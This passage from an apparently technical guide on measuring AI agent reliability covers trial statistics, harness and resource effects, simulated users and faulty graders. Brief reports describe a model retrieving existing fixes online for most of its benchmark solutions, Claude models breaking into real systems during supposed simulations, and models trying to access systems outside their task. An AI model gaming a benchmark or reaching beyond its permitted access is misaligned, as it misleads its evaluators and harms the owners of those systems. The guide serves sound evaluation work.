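In data from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 made an average of 10.4 tool calls per trial, of which 1.7 returned an error, so about 84% of calls worked. Raising 0.84 to the power of 10.4 predicts success in 16% of trials, but the agent succeeded in 66.5%. This calculation assumes that any failed call fails the trial, but the agent often recovered from errors, for example by correcting a failed look-up.

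Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the shortcut predicts, but their results are mixed. They assume medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones, and long tasks four times as many. On that assumption, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones. The average result on long tasks was 50.5%, compared with an average prediction of 46%. The slight rise on the longest tasks doesn't fit steady compounding either.

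They attribute the faster fall to clustered errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given average error rate, clustering makes a flawless run more likely. Suppose the insurance agent makes an error in 2% of its steps. If the errors are independent, 30% of its 60-step runs will have none. Now suppose the agent is confused in one run out of ten, with errors in 11% of steps, and makes errors in only 1% of steps in the other nine. The average is still 2%, but 49% of runs will have no errors, because the confused runs contain so many of the errors. Success can still fall quickly if the error rate rises during a run, for instance because the agent loses track of earlier facts.

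Errors also differ in how much they affect the outcome. An agent can correct a badly formed query at once, but a misread date can end up on the form. A per-step error rate counts both the same, so it can't replace trials of the whole task.

### Variation between tasks and between trials

The contrast between Agents A and B leads to a general way of calculating the margin of error. Suppose that a team draws T tasks at random from the kind of work it cares about and runs each one K times. The variance of the average score is then:

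between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × K)

Between-task variance is how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and within-task variance is how much the results of a single task differ from trial to trial. Running more trials per task reduces only the error from within-task variance.

The intraclass correlation is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. It is 0 for Agent A, whose tasks are all alike, and 1 for Agent B, whose results never change on the same task. For pass/fail results, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate.

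For example, an agent with a success rate of 80%, a between-task variance of 0.10 and a within-task variance of 0.06 has an intraclass correlation of 0.10/0.16, or about 0.63. The table gives this agent's standard error for 100 tasks, in percentage points. A 95% margin of error is about twice as large.

| What the team wants to estimate | 1 trial per task | 10 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's success rate on new tasks of the same kind | 4.0 | 3.3 |
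| The difference between two versions, each tested on its own 100 tasks | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| The difference between two versions tested on the same 100 tasks | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Running the same 100 tasks ten times as often hardly improves the estimate for new tasks, because there are still only 100 examples of the work. The extra trials greatly improve a comparison of two versions on the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out. The last row, which covers this comparison, assumes that the versions differ by the same amount on every task. A real change often fixes some tasks and breaks others, and a task that the old version always passed has no room to improve. This variation between tasks adds error that only more tasks can reduce.

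A frequent mistake is to treat all trials as independent, as one formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* does. For 100 tasks with ten trials each, that formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points for new tasks, when it should be 3.3. Li and colleagues account for the grouping of trials by task and report a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5, despite its 10,140 trials. Treating those trials as independent would make the result look about four times as precise as it is.

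If new tasks are easy to obtain, a team should add them rather than repeat existing ones. In the example, running 1,000 tasks once each would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. But good tasks take experts' time to write, and a team that runs each task only once learns nothing about consistency. Even two runs give a rough estimate of consistency, because the within-task variance is half the share of tasks whose verdict changes between runs. Verdicts changed on 10.6% of tasks between the two runs of Qwen3.7 Max, so the variance is about 0.05.

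The intraclass correlation can be misleading as a measure of consistency, because it can be higher for an agent whose results vary more from trial to trial. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* used up to 64 trials per question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tool use. On the hardest GAIA questions, the value was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, which the paper presents as an improvement in consistency. But GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 44.2%. Those figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less because it nearly always failed. The correlation is most useful for comparing agents with similar scores on the same tasks. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply values of roughly 0.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.6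 for GPT-5.4, which fits with Opus having more tasks that it passed on every trial.

### How many trials a decision takes

The insurance company from the earlier example needs a success rate of 85% to release its agent, and measured 91%. If that result came from 100 different orders with one trial each, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 95%, so the true rate could still be below 85%. If it came from 182 successes in 200 orders, the interval is about 86% to 94%, so the agent passes.

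Comparing two versions takes many more trials. Suppose that the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the company wants to notice if a new one reaches 93%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). For independent trials, the number needed per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

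The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen risks. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, larger effects take far fewer trials to detect. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 trials per version.

Testing both versions on the same tasks lowers the number of trials needed. If the difference between the versions is the same on every task, the company can multiply that number by one minus the intraclass correlation. A correlation of 0.63 reduces the 1,350 trials to about 500, or five trials on each of 100 tasks.

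Bjarnason and colleagues make a similar calculation for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between full runs, a team needs nine runs per agent, or 4,500 trials, to detect a difference of two points, and 36 runs to detect a difference of one. The calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so this many runs can show that one agent is better on these tasks but not that it would be better on others.

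A team with only one trial per task for each version can use McNemar's test, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends. The test excludes tasks on which both versions got the same verdict and checks whether the rest favour one version more than chance would explain. Between the two runs of Qwen3.7 Max, 32 verdicts changed in one direction and 21 in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.17. A gap at least this large would appear in about one in six comparisons even if nothing about the agent had changed, as was the case here.

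### Stopping a test early

These numbers apply when the team fixes the sample size in advance. The answer is often clear sooner, but the team can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests solve this with stopping rules that account for repeated checks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies one such test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, to agents.

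Suppose that the company wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of passing one that has got worse. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

1. After each success, the total changes by ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
2. After each failure, it changes by ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.693.
3. If the total falls to −2.25, the agent passes. If it rises to 2.89, the agent fails. Otherwise the company runs another trial.

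Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, while a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error risks needs about 101. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives only 34 trials for the agent that has got worse, which doesn't follow from the formula.) If the true rate is around 85%, the average rises to about 80, and a single test can take much longer. A company should therefore set a maximum number of trials and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it. Bhardwaj treats "inconclusive" as a verdict alongside pass and fail, which is better than forcing a decision from too little evidence.

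In experiments with AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's own tool, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%. The roughly 47% reduction in the example is a safer expectation for an agent whose success rate is close to one of the two values. The tasks also have to be in random order, because if the simple insurance orders come first, the agent may pass before it has been given a difficult one.

Testing each task in a regression suite separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent tests and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 92%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. With 50 tests, the strongest evidence of a regression must be significant at the 0.1% level instead of 5%, so each task needs more trials to reveal a real fault.

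## Holding the test conditions fixed

Extra trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for differences between two test set-ups. If the insurance company tests its old agent in March and its new one in June, it may have changed its policy rules in between, and the provider may have changed the software that runs the model. Either change could explain a gap between the two scores.

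### What a second team would need

A team chooses which conditions to hold fixed based on what it wants to compare. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses on medical tasks and uses the same tasks, environments, model version, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds for all of them. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping, because these are part of what the study compares.

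The record has to cover every condition, including those a team changes on purpose. For the insurance agent, a second team would need the following:

| Condition | What the company records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, temperature, reasoning effort | A general model name may point to a newer version next month |
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions and tool descriptions | A single added line can change the score |
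| Harness | Code version; rules for summarising, retrying, stopping and handing over | A harness that drops old messages may drop a date the agent needs |
| Tools | Version, time limits and error messages of each tool | An unclear error message can send the agent the wrong way |
| Starting data | Copies of the patient's file, the policy rules and the blank form | A new rule can make a correct form wrong |
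| Memory | Empty, or a saved set of notes that every trial starts with | Notes from one trial can help the next |
| Clock | The date the agent sees, and how long it waits for replies | Some policy rules depend on the date |
| Network | The addresses the agent can reach | The agent may find the answer online |
| Computing limits | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power; trials run at once | The system may stop a run that needs more |
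| Budget | 90 actions, five million tokens, two working days | A larger budget leaves more room to recover from errors |
| Simulated clinic | Model, prompt, and the facts it may reveal | A helpful clinic makes the task easier |
| Faults | Which tool calls fail, when and how | Two agents should face the same faults |
| Results | Time of each trial, transcript, final state, grader version, crashed trials | Others can regrade the runs and see what the company left out |

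The company usually can't give real patients' files to an outside team, so it needs invented files or ones that no longer identify anyone.

The date is an easy test condition to overlook. Suppose the insurer accepts only drug trials from the past 12 months, and the patient stopped the second cheaper drug in November 2025. A request made in June 2026 meets the rule, but it would no longer do so in December 2026. If the test uses today's date, the correct answer will change even though the patient's file stays the same.

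Network access can change what a test measures. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems taken from real projects. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. If the live agent needs the web, a team can test it with saved copies of the pages it is likely to use.

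### Recreating the outside world

The insurance company can't test its agent on a real insurer's website, so it builds a sandbox with a working copy of one. Before each trial, it restores the patient's file, the policy rules and the website from a snapshot (a saved copy of their contents), clears the agent's memory and sets the clock. Each trial needs its own copy of the website, because if two trials shared one, the first trial's request would already be there during the second, and the check for exactly one request would fail.

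A snapshot also goes out of date. If the insurer adds a required field in October, a copy from September will accept forms that the live website rejects. The company has to compare the copy with the live website from time to time and update its version number whenever the copy changes.

Even large companies have trouble keeping such environments running. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that infrastructure issues limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. An agent that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500. Isolation can also fail. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

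A copy that always works would make the test too easy, so teams also inject faults. For example, the insurer's website could accept the form and then time out before confirming. An agent that resubmits without first checking whether the request exists will create a duplicate. This fault may be rare in live use, but the company can include it in each of 20 trials.

The result of a fault test depends on how much of the work the harness does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of harness support. Differences between models disappear when the harness handles every important step. They appear when the model has to do everything, but a weak model may then fail at copying out the records rather than at dealing with the fault. At the middle level, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip. For a release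 decision, the company should test with the level of support that the live agent has.

### Why a recording stops working

Building a working copy takes effort, so it is tempting to save the tool responses from one good run and play them back to the next version. This works only while the new version makes the same requests:

1. In the recorded run, the agent asked for the patient's prescriptions and then for the insurer's rules. The replay software saved each request with its response.
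2. The new version also asks for the prescriptions and gets the saved response.
3. It then asks for the pharmacy's records, to check whether the patient ever collected the drug. This is a sensible step, but the recording has no response to it.
4. The replay software has to return something. If it returns an error, the agent may decide that the pharmacy system is down and hand the case over. If it returns the closest match, the prescriptions, the agent may take the date of a prescription for the date of collection. A language model could write a response, but it would be making up medical facts. Calling the real system would mean that the conditions are no longer fixed.
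5. The response affects the agent's next request, so the run moves further from the recording.
6. Changes to data cause another problem. The new version enters 14 March on the draft form and reads the form back, but the recording returns the old version's entry, 2 March. The agent concludes that its edit failed and tries again.

A test that replays recordings favours versions that behave like the old one, even if a different approach would be better. Even a rerun of the old version can depart from the recording and fail, because two runs of the same agent usually diverge early. Recordings are still useful for testing the harness's own code, or for tools that only look up fixed facts, if the recording covers every request the agent could make. To test whole runs, the company needs tools that compute each response from the current state of the data.

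### Simulated users and real ones

The clinic's replies can't come from a recording either, because they depend on what the agent asks. A simulated user can answer any question, but it may be easier to deal with than a person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, which tests an agent on customer service for an airline and an online shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same roles with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

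The transcripts suggest why. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent had less to find out. People tended to say only that they needed help with a return. The researchers also prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in the study. On 50 tasks, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

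Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that the choice of simulator alone can change a result. On τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of trials when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated trials, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Task selection may partly explain the first difference, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, but it can't easily explain the second.

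Simulated users also represent some groups better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Research from 2025 had already raised doubts about simulated users. Zhou and colleagues cite two of these studies. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants don't make better simulated users, and Dou and colleagues found that simulators agreed more closely with human ratings when they had a profile of the user. Seshadri and colleagues report that, in online shopping sessions studied by Lu and colleagues, simulated shoppers took substantially different steps from real ones.

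Both 2026 experiments used paid participants playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from them too. The results still show that the insurance company shouldn't compare a success rate from simulated clinics directly with its 85% bar. Comparing two versions is safer, but can also mislead. A version that stops asking for missing dates will do just as well if the simulated clinic always volunteers them. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Staff at a few clinics could repeat those tasks for the insurance agent.

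### How much the harness changes a score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tried to standardize agent comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They selected nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and found that earlier work had used the same harness to test four or more of their models on only two of the benchmarks.

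HAL's software runs any agent that has a simple Python interface, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call and its cost. The researchers tested nine models in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. On three benchmarks, they compared specialised harnesses with a general-purpose one, which they call a "generalist scaffold".

The specialised harness was more accurate in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. The paper also describes two web agents with similar accuracy but a ninefold difference in cost. The agents used different models as well as different harnesses, so the harness may explain only part of the difference.

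Some failures came from the test set-up. On three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In another case, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find it, while the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some agents lost points for explaining in the answer field why they had no answer. The researchers had to discard all results from one customer-service harness after discovering that its examples included test tasks.

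Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The basic harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

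| Model | Basic harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness shifted a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model shifted the score by only 2.5 to 5. But the researchers deliberately chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed, which makes this pattern likely, and they don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere. In six cases, two models swapped ranks between harnesses, but three of these swaps depend on a lead of 0.5 points, which is one trial out of 200.

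Larger experiments show that the choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice of model, though neither is always more important. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four harnesses with four models, ran each task four times, and analysed 52,168 transcripts. On 45 software problems, the model MiniMax M3 scored 31% with the harness Codex CLI and 63% with OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36% with Codex CLI and 32% with OpenCode, so the better model depended on the harness. On a test of long-context planning, MiniMax scored 87% with Codex CLI and 21% with OpenCode, so its better harness depended on the task. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a separate coding study in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

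Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every published score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes where the agent runs, its tools, how the harness builds the model's input, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks the work, and what the agent is allowed to do. To compare models, they recommend either using one harness for all of them or testing each model with at least two. For a release decision, the insurance company can skip this comparison and test only the model and harness it will use. But if it wants to choose a new model, a published score from someone else's harness may lead it to pick the wrong one.

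### How computing limits change a score

Agents that write and run code also need memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) investigates why the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a strict maximum, so it stopped any run that exceeded it even briefly. The leaderboard's system let runs go somewhat over the recommended amount.

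Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the agent's success rate rose by six percentage points. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but success hardly changed, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost four more points because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory.

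In one task, some models began by installing large data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, their runs ended before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. The limit therefore affected which model looked better. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher maximum for each task, far enough apart to prevent accidental stops but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under three points unless the set-ups match. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure this. Even an agent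 that needs little memory, such as one that fills in forms, can run out of time when responses are slow.

### When the provider changes the model

Most companies rent their models and can't keep a copy. A provider may offer a general name that moves to each new version and a dated name that stays with one. The dated name is better for testing, but it doesn't prevent every change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind an address without notice. Services that pass requests to several providers could also supply copies with different numerical precision under one name. OpenAI also removed a setting from its interface for two models, which broke several harnesses.

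Providers also retire old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it had been unavailable since October 2025. Once a model is gone, a second team can regrade saved transcripts but can't run new trials. The insurance company should therefore run the old and new models on the same tasks while both are available. It can also rerun a small fixed set every day, which may reveal changes the provider hasn't announced.

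Replacing the model can make existing prompts unsuitable. Suppose the old model often forgot attachments, so an engineer told it to attach anything that might help. A new model that follows instructions more literally might send the insurer the patient's entire medical history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains that the company adjusts its coding agent's harness before each new model because each behaves slightly differently.

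In one such adjustment, Anthropic added strict word limits to the prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. It found no harm in several weeks of internal tests and released the change with the model on 16 April. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed that the word limits had lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

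### Faults that users noticed first

A model can also get worse when neither its version nor the prompt has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
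- From 25 August, an error sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change made the same day exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problem. The company says this was because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were too noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

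The size of the first bug also helps to explain this. Later messages from an affected user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while most noticed nothing. Suppose that 0.8% of an agent's runs go to the wrong server and all of them fail. If the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, its success rate would drop to 89.3%, and a company would need about 28,000 independent trials of each version to detect the difference reliably. A test with a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss it, but the bug would affect thousands of people in a million. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

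The April 2026 report on Claude Code describes two more changes that users noticed. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to make it respond faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users found the agent less capable, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

The other was a bug in a change Anthropic made to the harness on 26 March. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it deleted it again at every later turn. The agent kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

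The insurance agent could have the same kind of bug. In live use, it may wait a day for a clinic to reply, but a simulated clinic answers within seconds, so a test might never include a long pause. Moving the agent's clock forward may not help if the harness or the provider measures idle time with a different clock. The company would need at least a few trials with real waits.

### Testing what users get

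Anthropic employees often used a different version of Claude Code from the public, which was part of the problem. The company has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. The three changes also did not affect its developer interface (API), so a test that called the model directly would have missed them all.

Conversely, a test can leave out protections that the product has. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. About one in three of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is plausible, since Anthropic and Meta had earlier told Proof News that their developer interfaces didn't include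 their chatbots' election safeguards. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, so missing safeguards may not explain the errors.

An agent's behavior can differ greatly between test conditions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the live product's harness and prompt than in the research set-up. This figure comes from one evaluation by the model's developer, so it may not hold for other products or risks.

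The insurance company should therefore test the same build it plans to release, with the same permissions, filters and approval steps, and replace only the outside systems. If it has to switch something off for the test, such as a filter that blocks messages to unknown addresses, it should list the change in the record, because the results then describe an agent without that filter.

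## Grading a long run

When a run ends, a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. Extra trials can't correct a faulty grader, because it can make the same mistake every time. A company therefore has to test its graders as well as its agent.

### Code, LLM judges and experts

Grading with code is fast and cheap, and the same result always gets the same verdict. Anthropic warns that code can also reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge can assess free text and accept several good answers, but its verdicts vary and somebody has to compare them with an expert's. Experts are slow and expensive, so a team should save them for hard cases and for checking the other graders.

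All three can examine the outcome or the transcript. The insurance company could divide the work like this:

| Grader | Outcome | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The insurer's website holds exactly one request, under the right patient number, with every required field and document | The agent opened only this patient's file, wrote only to this patient's clinic and took at most 90 actions |
| LLM judge | Every clinical statement on the form agrees with the file | Every message to the clinic asks for the missing fact and makes no unsupported claim |
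| Nurse | In a borderline case, the evidence meets the insurer's rule | The agent had good reason to hand the case to an employee |

A run should pass only if it passes every check. If the company averaged the scores instead, a neat and complete form could make up for an invented medical fact.

An LLM judge should also not be able to overturn a failed code check. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe a test they built on this principle. Code checks the facts, such as whether a booking exists, and the judge assesses only things like the quality of the agent's messages. The test's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. The designers used their own tasks, so the method may do less well on others.

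LLM judges need narrow questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, used five to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. One criterion, for example, was whether any email contained an API key (a password for software), rather than whether it contained sensitive information. The insurance company could likewise ask whether the start date on the form matches the first prescription in the file, which is easier to answer consistently than whether the form is accurate.

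### When the check itself is wrong

Two quick tests reveal many faulty graders. A known correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail.

τ-bench, the customer-service test, failed the second of these. Some of its airline tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right result is an unchanged database, which an agent can also achieve by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The problem persists in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) counts 23 airline tasks that give full marks for doing nothing.

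*Veritas* also tried the first test on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. The reference solutions failed the tasks' own checks on 22 of 66 tasks, though the test set-up may have caused some of these failures.

The insurance company will have similar cases, in which the right result is no request. Its grader should check that the agent handed the case to an employee and explained what was missing.

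Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first part, task validity, asks whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure. The second, outcome validity, asks whether a pass from the grader really means that the agent completed the task. The third covers how openly a benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The errors went in both directions:

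- KernelBench asks agents to write code for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or its layout in memory, which inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. Websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.
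- CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until the developers corrected it.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a newer test of research agents. A separate agent calculates each score on data that the research agent can't access, and another checks the transcripts for cheating.

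Code that checks a run against an expected result can still grade it wrongly if that result is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's success criteria as unambiguous because code compares the final database with a target. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

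Those averages imply that agents passed a faulty task on all five attempts only about 1.6% of the time. Part of the increase was inevitable, because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse. Kirgis and colleagues then checked each task by hand, so low scores weren't their only evidence. The same search would work for a company's own tests. Anthropic likewise treats a task that a strong model never passes as probably broken. The flight booking that Opus 4.5 was marked as failing shows why a stronger agent may do worse.

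Vaghasiya and colleagues measured grading errors more directly. Three experts read the transcripts of 496 runs on four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Main grader | Runs | Verdicts that experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Code | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | 200 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 30.5% |

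In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the run. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent only transferred the call. The database did not change, no criterion required a return, and the agent passed.

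How the code checks a result also matters. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. On WebArena, which compares the agent's answer with an expected text, 21.7% of those runs were acceptable. On WorkArena, where code inspects the records the agent was supposed to change, none of 24 failures was a grading error. A sample of 24 could still miss an error rate of up to about 12%, but the result supports checking records rather than wording where both are possible.

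Repairs to a benchmark can change its scores a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two versions of Terminal-Bench. After repairs, the average pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% on one task and from 5.0% to 80.0% on another. On a third it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old grader had accepted bad work after a broken installation left it without a correct answer to compare with. Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable unless the team regrades the old transcripts.

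### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

A correct check may still cover only part of the job. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with what the maintainers of two large open-source projects would expect of new code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests human developers had written for those tasks. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without more work.

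Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole task.

This early result comes from an old model and very few runs. Only four attempts passed, so the true share of passing attempts that are acceptable could be as high as about half. Kirgis and colleagues cite later evidence of a similar share, a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues in which maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap between passing tests and being acceptable, but a company that releases a coding agent on test results alone still can't tell how much work the agent leaves for others.

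### What the outcome leaves out

An agent can reach its goal and still break the rules during a run, and the outcome may not show the violation. For example, the insurance agent might open another patient's file and close it again.

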